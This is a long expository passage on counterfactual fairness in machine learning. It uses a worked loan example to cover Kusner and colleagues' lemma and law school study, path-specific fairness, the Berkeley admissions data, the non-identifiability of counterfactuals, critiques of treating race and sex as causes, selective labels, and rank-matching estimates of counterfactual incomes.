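Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute A in the causal graph. The proof uses the three steps for computing a counterfactual.

Let W be any variable that is not a descendant of A. The distribution of W, or of any function of such variables, is the same whether A is set to a or a′. Abduction uses the person's actual row, so it gives the same distribution of background factors for both values. Action changes only the equation for A. Prediction computes W from its direct causes, their direct causes, and so on back to the background factors. A is not among these causes, because W would then be a descendant of A. So for any given background factors, W has the same value under a and a′, and so does any function of such variables.

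The skill rule takes A and income as inputs, and income is a descendant of A. But income − 10A equals skill under the model, so the rule depends only on skill and the lemma applies. The income rule does not subtract 10A, so it still depends on A through income.

The lemma does not guarantee that a predictor is any good. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that flipping a coin satisfies the definition. Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, treats it as a limit on the information a predictor may use. Within that limit, an organisation can choose the most accurate predictor.

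### How dropping the attribute can create unfairness

Kusner and colleagues use a car insurance example to show that removing race from a fair model can make it unfair. An insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer can observe the car's colour and the driver's race, but not aggressiveness.

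In their linear version, X measures the preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate:

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

In a numerical example, all three coefficients are 1, U has a variance of 1, and A is 0 or 1 for equal numbers of people, so A has a variance of 0.25. A least-squares regression of Y on X alone has a slope equal to the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, or 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8. Changing a driver's race from 0 to 1 raises X by 1 and the predicted accident rate by 0.8, while the true rate stays the same.

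A regression on both X and A gives the prediction X − A, which equals U. Subtracting A cancels any change in X that comes from race, so this predictor is counterfactually fair. The skill rule does the same with income.

Including the protected attribute A in a regression does not always make its predictions fair. Kusner and colleagues also describe a university that predicts students' success after graduation, where discrimination affects that success directly. The outcome is Y = γU + ηA, where U is unobserved. A regression on X and A reproduces this outcome exactly, including the term ηA, so the prediction changes by η when A changes from 0 to 1. To make fair predictions, the university would have to infer U and predict from U alone.

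### When even a perfect forecast fails

The university example implies that even a perfect prediction of the true outcome is not counterfactually fair if the protected attribute affects that outcome. Suppose a prejudiced employer turns down a qualified applicant, who then cannot repay a loan. A lender who correctly predicted the default would fail the test, because the same person would have got the job and repaid the loan as a member of the other group.

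Silva takes seriously the objection that ignoring this risk may not help the borrower. If customers avoid a business because of its owner's ethnicity, an owner who gets a loan thanks to a fairer prediction may still end up in debt. He suggests that lenders could use an ordinary forecast to rule out extreme cases and counterfactually fair scores to rank everyone else. Government or charity funds could also cover part of the losses, so that borrowers and banks don't bear them all.

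A failed test is therefore not evidence that a lender's forecasts are inaccurate. The income rule might predict repayment better than the skill rule, since people repay out of their income, including any part of it that results from unequal pay.

### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a counterfactually fair predictor. Each requires stronger assumptions than the one before but can use more of the information in the data.

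**Level 1** uses only recorded features that are not descendants of A. The analyst must know which features these are but doesn't need any equations. Often there are few such features or none. In the loan table, the only feature besides A is income, which is a descendant of A, so a Level 1 lender could only treat everyone alike or draw lots. Silva stresses how much this differs from fairness through unawareness, which removes A but keeps everything A has affected.

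**Level 2** adds unobserved variables, such as knowledge or talent, that partly determine the recorded features. For each person, the analyst samples several plausible values of these variables given that person's recorded data, then trains the predictor on the samples. To make a prediction for a new person, the analyst samples values for that person and averages the resulting predictions.

**Level 3** assumes equations that determine the background factors exactly from a person's row. Usually each feature is a function of its causes plus an error term. The analyst subtracts the value predicted from its causes and uses the remainder as an input. The loan model is at Level 3, with skill as the error term.

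### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tested Levels 2 and 3 on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade (FYA) from their entrance exam score (LSAT) and earlier grade-point average (GPA). The protected attributes were race (R) and sex (S). They believed that both attributes affect all three measures, so they had no features for a Level 1 predictor.

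Their Level 2 graph has arrows from race, sex and an unobserved variable, knowledge (K), to each of the three measures. The equations are

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b_G + w_GK K + w_GR R + w_GS S, σ_G)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + w_LK K + w_LR R + w_LS S))
- FYA ~ Normal(w_FK K + w_FR R + w_FS S, 1).

The b terms are constants and the w terms are weights, which the researchers estimated from the data. No arrow runs from race or sex to K, so a predictor based on K alone is fair under this model. But the researchers use race and sex to estimate K, so two students with the same scores can have different estimates of knowledge.

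The Level 3 model replaces knowledge with a separate error term for each measure:

- GPA = b_G + w_GR R + w_GS S + ε_G
- LSAT = b_L + w_LR R + w_LS S + ε_L
- FYA = b_F + w_FR R + w_FS S + ε_F.

The researchers predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from the actual values, and used the two remainders to predict first-year grades. The table compares the resulting errors on students held out for testing.

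| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Error terms for GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The error was about 6% higher for Fair K than for the full model, and about 5% higher for Fair Add. Removing only race and sex from the full model raised it by about 2%. These results on real grades suggest that the loss of accuracy was modest here.

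#### What the fairness check assumes

The study's evidence about fairness comes from simulated students, because no one can observe the grades a student would have had as a person of another race. The researchers assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the survey, and used it to generate students with their original attributes and again with changed ones. They compared the distributions of predicted grades for the two versions.

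The full model's predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, and the unaware model showed a similar pattern with smaller shifts. The result for sex follows from the fitted weights, which were similar for men and women (0.93 and 1.06 in the GPA equation, and 1.1 for both in the LSAT equation). If sex actually affects grades through something the model leaves out, this check would not detect that effect.

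Fair K passes by construction, because it is judged with a model in which race and sex don't affect knowledge. Kusner and colleagues defend this design by arguing that causal methods are normally tested on simulations where their assumptions hold. That is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but a law school can't tell from such a test whether its own predictor is fair to its applicants.

Other researchers have drawn the graph differently for the same survey. *FairPFN* (2025) adds arrows from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to first-year grades, because each comes before the next. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses an algorithm to find most of the arrows, after assuming that nothing in the data affects race or gender and that first-year grades affect nothing else.

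#### Police stops

Kusner and colleagues also modelled 38,609 stops of men by New York police in 2014. Police arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. The researchers modelled arrests, searches and the use of force as effects of race and an unobserved factor called "criminality", which they assumed was independent of race. In the model, the whole difference in arrest rates is therefore due to race. They offer the model only as an illustration and do not claim a solid theoretical basis for it.

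Loftus and colleagues later gave a reason to doubt the independence assumption. Police data cover only people whom officers chose to stop. If officers stop members of one group on weaker grounds, race and the other reasons for a stop become correlated in the data, even if they are unrelated in the population. A lender's data have a similar problem if group membership affects who applies for a loan.

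### Allowing some causal routes and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of the protected attribute A on the decision as unfair. Path-specific versions forbid only some of the causal routes from A to the decision. To compute the counterfactual, the analyst passes the changed value of A along the forbidden routes and the actual value along the others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) shows that forbidding every route gives counterfactual fairness.

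Suppose the income gap of 10 thousand in the loan model has two sources. Members of group 1 earn 6 thousand more because they tend to work in better-paid occupations, and another 4 thousand because employers pay them more for the same work. An analyst who considers occupation a free choice may allow the first source and forbid the second. Applicant 6's counterfactual income would then be 47 + 4 = 51.

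The table shows how many decisions change under three views of what is unfair. All three forbid the lender from using A directly.

| Forbidden effects of A | Income rule | Skill rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use by the lender only | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 (applicants 3, 5 and 6) |
| Direct use and unequal pay for the same work | 2 of 8 (applicants 3 and 6) | 2 of 8 (applicants 3 and 6) |
| Direct use and the whole income gap | 4 of 8 (applicants 2, 3, 6 and 7) | 0 of 8 |

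The first row is the attribute flip, which amounts to allowing every effect that passes through income. In the second row, the income rule corrects too little and the skill rule corrects too much. A rule that subtracted 4 thousand from group 1's incomes would pass at any threshold.

#### Who decides which routes are fair

A well-known dispute of this kind concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and men and women were admitted at about the same rates within departments.

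Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department choice a "resolving variable" if the analyst accepts gender's influence on it as non-discriminatory. Under their sceptical view, every causal path from the protected attribute is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. Under their benevolent view, a path is a problem only if it passes through a proxy the analyst has singled out, such as a name.

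If department choice is a resolving variable, meaning that gender may legitimately affect admission through it, the admission figures give little sign of discrimination against women. Without that exemption, the conclusion is the opposite. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if gender, department and admission have no hidden common causes, full counterfactual fairness requires equal overall admission rates. Berkeley's rates were far from equal.

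The data can't show which view is right. Loftus and colleagues note that the researchers who first analysed the Berkeley figures concluded that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, so their choice of department was not entirely free.

The answer can also depend on the job. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, argue that an employer may reasonably use a fitness test to hire construction workers but not accountants, even if gender affects the results in the same way in both cases. They also cite a US appeals court, which in 1996 described the central question in employment discrimination as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or other protected group and everything else had been the same. They interpret this as forbidding only the direct route, which means the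 income rule would pass.

#### Following one route through a graph

When routes overlap, the analyst must keep two versions of some variables. In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both a student's preparation for college and their admissions test score. Preparation also affects the score. A college may accept the effect of race through preparation but reject its effect through access to test coaching.

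The calculation starts with the student's opportunities under their actual race and under another race. The analyst computes preparation from the actual opportunities, then computes the counterfactual test score from that preparation and the counterfactual opportunities. Finally, the analyst applies the college's admission rule to that score and the student's actual race. Leaving race unchanged in this last step allows the college to consider race directly, for example in an affirmative action policy.

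#### Results on real data

Nabi and Shpitser limit the average size of the forbidden effect while fitting a model. Using the COMPAS data on reoffending, they allowed race to affect predictions through prior convictions but forbade its direct effect. In an unrestricted model, changing race from white to African-American while holding prior convictions at their original level multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. They required this ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, compared with 64.0% for a model that dropped race.

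They allowed the effect through prior convictions only as an illustration. If heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods leads to more convictions for the same behaviour, part of that effect is arguably unfair too. The restriction also applies to an average, so the forbidden effect may still influence an individual defendant's prediction.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct each person's features instead. They infer the person's background factors, set the protected attribute to a baseline value along the forbidden routes only, and recompute the features those routes affect. With group 0 as the baseline, applicant 3's income would fall from 52 thousand to 48 thousand, because the correction would remove the 4 thousand for unequal pay but keep the 6 thousand for occupation.

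They tested this on Berkeley records that they had altered to favour men directly. A model using both sex and department predicted the altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy, and one using department alone with 67.9%. Their method reached 67.1%, close to the second figure, as expected if it removed the direct effect of sex and kept the information about department.

The correction fails if the inferred background factors still contain information about the protected attribute. This can happen when the equations have the wrong form, because any effect of the attribute that they leave out ends up in the error term. If group 1's real advantage in pay were a percentage rather than a fixed 10 thousand, subtracting 10 thousand would leave some of that advantage in the inferred "skill" of high earners.

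Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a training penalty that makes the distribution of the inferred factors similar across groups. On the Adult census data, the penalty greatly reduced the difference between men and women. After 15,000 training steps, the corrected predictions were 79.4% accurate, compared with 82.7% without the correction. By 20,000 steps, their accuracy had fallen to 74.0%, no better than a dummy classifier's.

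## Why data cannot settle what the counterfactual would have been

The loan table lacks two facts about applicant 6. The first is what this person would have earned in group 1, and so what decision they would have received. The second is whether they would have repaid the loan that the lender refused them under the income rule. The second is easier to study because it depends only on a different decision, which the lender could have made, while the first depends on a different protected attribute.

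### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose skill has a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and doesn't depend on group. Model 1 is the equation from the previous section, income = skill + 10A. Model 2 is

income = skill if A = 0, and income = 100 − skill if A = 1.

Both models give group 0 a normal distribution of incomes with a mean of 45. In group 1, the mean is 45 + 10 = 55 under model 1 and 100 − 45 = 55 under model 2. Adding a constant to a normal variable, or reversing its sign, leaves the shape and spread unchanged. The two models therefore predict the same distribution of incomes for group 1 as well, so a lender could not tell which model was right even with data on a million applicants.

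Under model 2, the trait that raises income in group 0 lowers it in group 1. That seems unlikely for skill in general, but less so for a trait such as assertiveness, if employers reward it in men and resent it in women. Any reason to reject model 2 must come from outside the table.

The two models give different counterfactual rows. Applicant 5 is in group 0 and has an income of 53, so their skill is 53. In group 1 they would earn 63 under model 1 but 47 under model 2.

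| Applicant | Group (A) | Income | Income in other group, model 1 | Income in other group, model 2 | Income rule's decision changes, model 1 | Income rule's decision changes, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62 | 52 | 38 | no | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 56 | 46 | 44 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 52 | 42 | 48 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 44 | 34 | 56 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 53 | 63 | 47 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0 | 47 | 57 | 53 | yes | yes |
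| 7 | 0 | 43 | 53 | 57 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0 | 36 | 46 | 64 | no | yes |

With the income rule, 4 of 8 decisions change under model 1 and all 8 change under model 2. With the skill rule, none change under model 1 and all 8 change under model 2, because under model 2 each person's adjusted income becomes 90 minus its old value, which moves everyone across the cut-off of 45. Two auditors could therefore agree on every row of data and on the causal graph but disagree about whether the skill rule is fair to everyone or to no one.

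These models are the two extremes: a person's incomes in the two groups are perfectly positively correlated under model 1 and perfectly negatively correlated under model 2. Any correlation in between would also fit the data. If the correlation were zero, applicant 5's actual income would not help predict their income in group 1. With a standard deviation of 8, they would have a 73% chance of earning at least 50 in group 1, the same as anyone else from group 0.

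### What a perfect experiment would show

Suppose a researcher could randomly assign people to the two groups at birth and record their incomes decades later. Under both models, average income would be 10 thousand higher in group 1, with the same spread in both groups. The researcher still couldn't tell which model is right, because she would see each person's income in only one group.

The models differ in who gains from being in group 1. Under model 1, everyone gains 10 thousand. Under model 2, the gain in thousands is 100 − 2 × skill, so applicant 8 gains 28 thousand and applicant 5 loses 6 thousand. The average gain is still 10 thousand because average skill is 45.

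Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations usually can't be falsified, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations produce the same distributions. They regard the untestable parts of a model as conjectures, which an analyst should revise if someone measures a previously hidden variable. A skills test, for example, would count against model 2 if people with higher scores earned more in both groups. But test scores would not explain all the variation in income, and the same ambiguity would remain for the rest.

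If an analyst therefore gives up on individuals and tests only whether the average effect is zero, the test can miss opposite effects on different people that cancel out, as in the previous section's example. Kusner and colleagues point out that anyone who insists there are no such effects is still making a claim about individual counterfactuals.

### The general result

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that a quantity is not identifiable if two models with the same graph and the same observed distributions give it different values. Models 1 and 2 do this for the number of changed decisions, so that number is not identifiable.

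Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, prove that the problem extends beyond examples like this one. If at least one recorded feature lies on a causal route from the protected attribute to the decision, the measures behind counterfactual fairness cannot be computed from observational data and the causal graph, even when the analyst knows the whole graph and the background factors are independent of each other.

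They distinguish two versions of the criterion. The unit-level version requires that, for every possible set of background factors u,

Ŷ_{A←a}(u) = Ŷ_{A←a′}(u).

The population-level version requires only that, among people with identical recorded data, predictions have the same distribution in the actual and counterfactual cases.

The population-level version averages over everyone who shares a row, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose two applicants have identical rows, and a loan officer approves the one who interviews better. If changing their group would reverse both decisions, the approval rate for that row would still be one half. The decisions would satisfy the population-level version but fail the unit-level version for both people. For a classifier that uses only the recorded columns, the two versions are equivalent, because everyone with a given row has the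 same actual decision.

Plečko and Bareinboim read the original definition as a unit-level one and call its notation confused. But Kusner and colleagues treat U as random, with a distribution that depends on the person's row, which fits the population-level version better. The proof covers both versions.

Their example concerns salaries at a startup, with A = 1 for men:

- performance = −A + U₁
- salary = A + performance + U₂.

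U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables with a mean of zero. Women perform one unit better on average, and an executive's bias adds one unit to men's salaries. These effects cancel for every employee, so salaries satisfy both versions of the criterion even though the executive pays men more for the same performance. If we reverse the sign of U₁ in the first equation for men only, the data and the graph stay the same, because U₁ is symmetric around zero. But a man with U₁ = 0.5 would then earn one unit more if he were a woman, so salaries fail both versions.

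If the graph has the form Plečko and Bareinboim assume, an analyst can still compute some causal quantities from data: the average effect of the attribute, its average effect within one group, and its average effect among people who share characteristics that the attribute doesn't influence. A rule that uses only such characteristics also passes the counterfactual test whatever the equations are, which is why the Level 1 predictors in the previous section are attractive. For other rules, the analyst needs extra assumptions that single out one model.

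Plečko and Bareinboim consider the demand for a full model extreme, and say that supplying one would mean reading decision-makers' minds or having access to companies' internal systems. This overstates the difficulty for an auditor who can run the lender's classifier and so knows that part of the model. But the auditor still can't look up how schools and employers turned the applicant's background into an income.

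### Unknown graphs, hidden causes and missing applicants

Models 1 and 2 have the same graph, but analysts may disagree about the graph too. Suppose postcode correlates with race in a lender's data. If race affects where people live, a counterfactual change of race may also change the postcode. If race and postcode are related only through a shared historical cause, the postcode stays the same. A lender that refuses everyone from one postcode could fail the counterfactual test under the first graph but would pass under the second.

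Kusner and colleagues try to close this gap by also treating the causes of protected attributes as protected. For example, if a mother's race affects an applicant's race, the mother's race should be protected too. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that analysts can rarely measure all these causes. They cite China's one-child policy, which applied mainly in cities and shifted the sex ratio there towards boys, making sex and location related although neither caused the other. They also found that race is associated with age and sex in the COMPAS data, and sex with age and race in the Adult data. Race does not determine sex, so some other process must explain these associations, and neither dataset records it.

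A hidden common cause can again change the test results for the loan rules. Suppose group 1 lives mostly in a high-wage region, and region explains the whole income gap. Changing someone's group but not their region would then leave their income unchanged. Under the income rule, 0 of 8 decisions would change, and under the skill rule, 3 of 8 would, the same results as the attribute flip. The ideal experiment would help here, because randomly assigned groups would have equal average incomes.

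Makhlouf and colleagues give an example about firing teachers, in which the sensitive attribute is whether a teacher's class started the year with low or high scores. The firing rate is 5.8% for both groups of teachers, which looks fair. But schools in rich areas have more high-scoring classes, and the area also affects firing. If every teacher in the population had a low-scoring class, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with about 4.4% if every teacher had a high-scoring class. Computing these figures requires data on each school's area, without which the analyst would have only the two equal rates.

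The data can also mislead because of who is in them, as with the police stops in the previous section. If applicant 8 had expected a refusal and never applied, average income in group 0 would rise from 44.75 to 47.7 thousand, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 8.75 to 5.8 thousand. An analyst who used the smaller gap to estimate the effect of group membership would adjust too little.

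### Whether race and sex can be changed in a model

The discussion so far assumes that "the same person in the other group" has a definite meaning, but some philosophers and social scientists doubt that it does when the groups are races or sexes.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) criticizes modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal model represents a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. The path-specific calculations in the previous section relied on this assumption to remove the 4 thousand due to unequal pay while keeping the 6 thousand due to occupation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex can't be separated from its supposed effects like this, because many of them are part of what sex is as a social category.

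They explain the idea with religion. Someone could draw a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and believe in papal infallibility. But these practices and beliefs help make Catholicism what it is, much as a molecule needs both its hydrogen atoms to be water. If all Catholics began attending synagogue on Saturdays instead, the graph would imply that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same other effects. The argument is about the category, so it allows for an individual Catholic who skips Mass.

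To draw a causal arrow from sex to choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case, one must assume that sex would be the same thing if men and women chose the same departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association between mathematics and men is part of the social meaning of sex, and part of the reason sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, which people could use to argue about which ways of treating its members are wrongful.

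This is a serious problem for path-specific tests, which need the routes to be separable. The extent of the problem is less clear, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open how to decide which features make up a category and which are effects of it. For instance, an auditor would need to know whether lower pay is part of belonging to group 0 or a result of how employers treat its members.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask which theory of race a counterfactual test could rely on. Sceptics hold that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that race is a product of history and power. Kasirzadeh and Smart think that, on this view, an analyst arguably cannot vary race apart from the purpose of fighting injustice. The remaining option is to treat race as a biological trait, which they reject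 as scientifically outdated and likely to reinforce harmful associations. Their argument about constructivism is the most disputable, since a constructivist could accept that being assigned to a race changes how employers and police treat someone, and call that change an effect of the assignment.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also point out that a counterfactual depends on which imagined world counts as most similar to ours. Applicant 6 in group 1 might have had different parents or grown up in a different town, and someone has to decide which of these to hold fixed. They therefore want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

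In 2017, Kusner and colleagues had already defended this practice, calling it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They argued that changing race in a model is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, researchers can change the race an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of race perception either, and that the defence mainly serves to justify assumptions that are convenient for causal modelling.

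The experiment with names shows that perceived race can affect a decision. But it holds the rest of the application fixed, as an attribute flip does, so it can't measure how living a whole life in another group would have affected the decision.

### Changing the background instead of the attribute

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, try to avoid the dispute by leaving the protected attribute unchanged. Their method uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which also keep the equations fixed and vary the background conditions to find those that would explain a different decision.

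The analyst first infers a person's background factors and decides which of them the person could have changed. The analyst then draws many alternative values for those factors, runs each through the unchanged equations, and keeps the ones that lead to the other decision. The values kept show what it would have taken for this person to get that decision.

In the loan table under model 1, the income rule approves members of group 0 with a skill of at least 50 and members of group 1 with a skill of at least 40. Applicant 6, who is in group 0 and has a skill of 47, would have needed 3 more, while someone in group 1 with the same skill gets the loan. The skill rule requires 45 from everyone. The method finds the same unfairness in the income rule as counterfactual fairness does, without changing anyone's group.

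Bynum and colleagues turn this into several criteria. The analyst chooses an "opportunity set" of factors that people can reasonably be expected to change. One criterion requires that the values of these factors that would lead to an outcome have the same distribution for the individual as for the whole population. Others compare how much effort people need to change their outcome, measured as the distance from their present values to values that would lead to the other decision.

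Bynum and colleagues tested the first criterion on simulated hiring data with age as the protected attribute. When qualifications were balanced across age groups, every model that used only changeable factors met it. When one qualification was unbalanced, no model did, and they note that even a random predictor would fail. The failure reflects unequal access to the qualification, which an employer can't correct by changing the classifier. In a sample of 5,000 law students, adding the entrance exam score to the opportunity set similarly made all four predictors fail, including a random one and one designed to be counterfactually fair. An auditor who uses this criterion therefore needs to separate inequality in the applicants' circumstances from unfairness that the lender adds.

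The method still needs the equations. Under model 2, the income rule approves members of group 1 with a skill of *at most* 50, so the same data lead to a different account of what each group needs. Leaving the attribute fixed answers the objection about imagining someone with a different race or sex, but it doesn't make the result identifiable from the data.

### Loans that were never made

The second missing fact is whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This counterfactual changes only the lender's decision, and applicant 6 stays in group 0 with an income of 47, so the puzzle about identity does not arise. The lender still cannot check the answer because it sees repayment outcomes only for applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels.

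Suppose the four applicants approved by the income rule, 1, 2, 3 and 5, all repay. If the lender uses its records to compute how often it refuses people who would have repaid, the rate appears to be zero in both groups, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. In group 0 the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3/4, depending on how many of applicants 6, 7 and 8 would have repaid.

A similar problem arises when a decision changes an outcome instead of hiding it. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) imagine a model that perfectly predicts which students would fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. The model appears to make more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it correctly flagged passed with a tutor's help.

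Correcting the wrong error rate can do harm. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, simulate a school where 60% of the minority students who need a tutor already have one, compared with 40% in the majority. They consider a prediction tool whose error rates, measured against students' actual results, are equal across groups. If tutoring always works, their settings imply that the tool flags 38% of the minority students who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students who do. If the school followed the tool, the share of minority students in need who get a tutor would fall from 60% to 38%.

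Both papers therefore define errors by what would happen under a baseline decision. In the tutoring and child welfare examples, the baseline is no intervention. For loans, it is approval, since the lender wants to know who would repay. *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group among people who would have the same outcome under the baseline decision.

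These counterfactuals differ from those in counterfactual fairness, and the two can lead to opposite actions. Coston and colleagues describe a girl who is likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had been a boy might mean giving her no tutor, even though she needs one because of the discrimination. They think similar arguments apply to loans.

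### Estimating error rates for decisions not taken

To estimate a counterfactual error rate, the analyst uses people who received the baseline decision to predict what would have happened to similar people who didn't. Let q(x) be the share of approved applicants with features x who repaid. To estimate the share of a group's good borrowers whom a rule refuses, the analyst adds up q(x) over the group's refused members and divides by the sum of q(x) over all its members.

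Suppose loan officers used to decide at their own discretion. In their records, the repayment rate in both groups is 90% for incomes of at least 50, 80% for incomes from 40 to 50, and 50% for incomes below 40.

| Rule | Good borrowers refused, group 1 | Good borrowers refused, group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 0.8/3.5 = 23% | 2.1/3.0 = 70% |
| Skill rule | 1.7/3.5 = 49% | 1.3/3.0 = 43% |

With these invented repayment rates, the skill rule is much closer to equal treatment of good borrowers in the two groups.

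The calculation needs the same three assumptions as matching, but applied to approval instead of group membership. In particular, people with every combination of recorded features must have had some chance of approval, and among people with the same recorded features, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay.

These two conditions can be hard to satisfy together. If a lender has always used the income rule, it knows exactly why it approved each person, so no hidden reason for approval can distort the comparison. But it has never approved anyone with an income below 50, so it has no evidence about how such people repay. Loan officers with discretion may have approved some of them, but perhaps because of something in an interview that the table doesn't record. A lender could solve both problems by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though some of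 them would default. It would then see whether those particular people repay, whereas any experiment on A would still leave one of each person's two incomes unseen.

Coston and colleagues applied the approach to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The baseline decision was not to investigate, and the outcome was another referral within six months. A standard model trained on actual outcomes underestimated the risk to families whom an investigation had helped. At the existing investigation rate, it would have screened out nearly half of the children whom the authorities later placed outside their homes. A model trained to predict risk without an investigation would have flagged 73% of these children for investigation.

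The choice of evaluation also changed the conclusion about race. The second model's risk estimates seemed inaccurate in ways that differed by race when compared with actual outcomes, because Black families were more likely to have had an investigation that reduced their risk. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white families when compared with estimated outcomes without an investigation. Nobody could observe the true counterfactual outcomes, so Coston and colleagues also compared the models with social workers' later decisions, which is useful evidence if social workers judge risk well.

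Both papers improve on the simple calculation with a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines a prediction of the outcome with an estimate of each person's chance of receiving the baseline decision. For a loan, the estimate starts with the predicted chance of repayment. If the applicant got the loan, the analyst adds the prediction error divided by the chance of approval. An applicant with a predicted repayment chance of 0.8 and an approval chance of 0.25 counts as 0.8 + 0.2/0.25 = 1.6 if they repaid and 0.8 − 0.8/0.25 = −2.4 if they defaulted. Neither number can be one person's probability of repaying, but the average over many applicants is a good estimate of the repayment rate if either the outcome model or the approval model is right. The resulting criteria therefore compare error rates between groups and can't establish whether applicant 6 would have repaid.

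## Estimating the missing counterfactual row in a table

To run a counterfactual test on applicant 6, an auditor has to enter an income in a group 1 row that nobody has observed. Software can now do this automatically, but many answers fit the data, so each method relies on an assumption to select one. That assumption is obvious in a simple regression but much harder to see in a neural network.

The examples below use the population from the previous section. Incomes, in thousands, are normally distributed with a mean of 45 in group 0 and 55 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 8 in both.

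### Regression residuals

The calculation behind Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 law school predictor can also produce a full counterfactual row. For each column that A affects, the analyst fits a regression on A and any columns that A does not affect, then adds the person's residual to the prediction for the other group.

Fitted to the eight applicants alone, the regression predicts an income of 44.75 for group 0 and 53.5 for group 1. Applicant 6 earns 47, so their residual is 2.25 and their counterfactual income is 53.5 + 2.25 = 55.75. That is close to the 57 from model 1, but eight people are far too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups runs from about −4 to 21, so applicant 6's counterfactual income could be between 43 and 68. With 400 people in each group and a similar spread, the interval would extend only about 1 thousand either side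 of the estimated gap.

We can't test the assumption that everyone keeps the same residual in the other group, even with more data. The assumption fails if the groups have different spreads. Suppose the standard deviation in group 1 were 16. Someone in group 0 with an income of 61 is two standard deviations above average, but the residual method would give them 71 in group 1, only one standard deviation above that group's average. The generated incomes would be less spread out than group 1's real incomes. The method also doesn't extend naturally to categorical variables such as occupation, which have no residual.

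### Matching ranks between groups

Rank matching fixes the problem with spreads. It finds a person's percentile in their own group and looks up the value at that percentile in the other group. If F₀(m) is the share of group 0 with an income of m or less, and F₁ is the same for group 1, the counterfactual income of someone in group 0 is

m′ = F₁⁻¹(F₀(m)).

Applicant 6's income of 47 is at the 60th percentile of group 0. The 60th percentile of group 1 is 57, which matches model 1's estimate. If group 1 had a standard deviation of 16, the person earning 61 would move to 87, because each income is two standard deviations above the average of its group.

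Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, show exactly how much this method assumes. Suppose a single background factor determines income within each group, and income always rises or always falls smoothly as that factor increases. Suppose also that the groups are comparable once the analyst accounts for the columns that A does not affect. Then only two formulas fit the data. One is rank matching, and the other reverses the ranks:

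m′ = F₁⁻¹(1 − F₀(m)).

Model 2 reverses ranks, so it moves applicant 6 from the 60th percentile of group 0 to the 40th percentile of group 1, where the value is 53. The skill rule approves applicant 6 at 57 but refuses them at 53, so its decision depends on whether people keep their rank.

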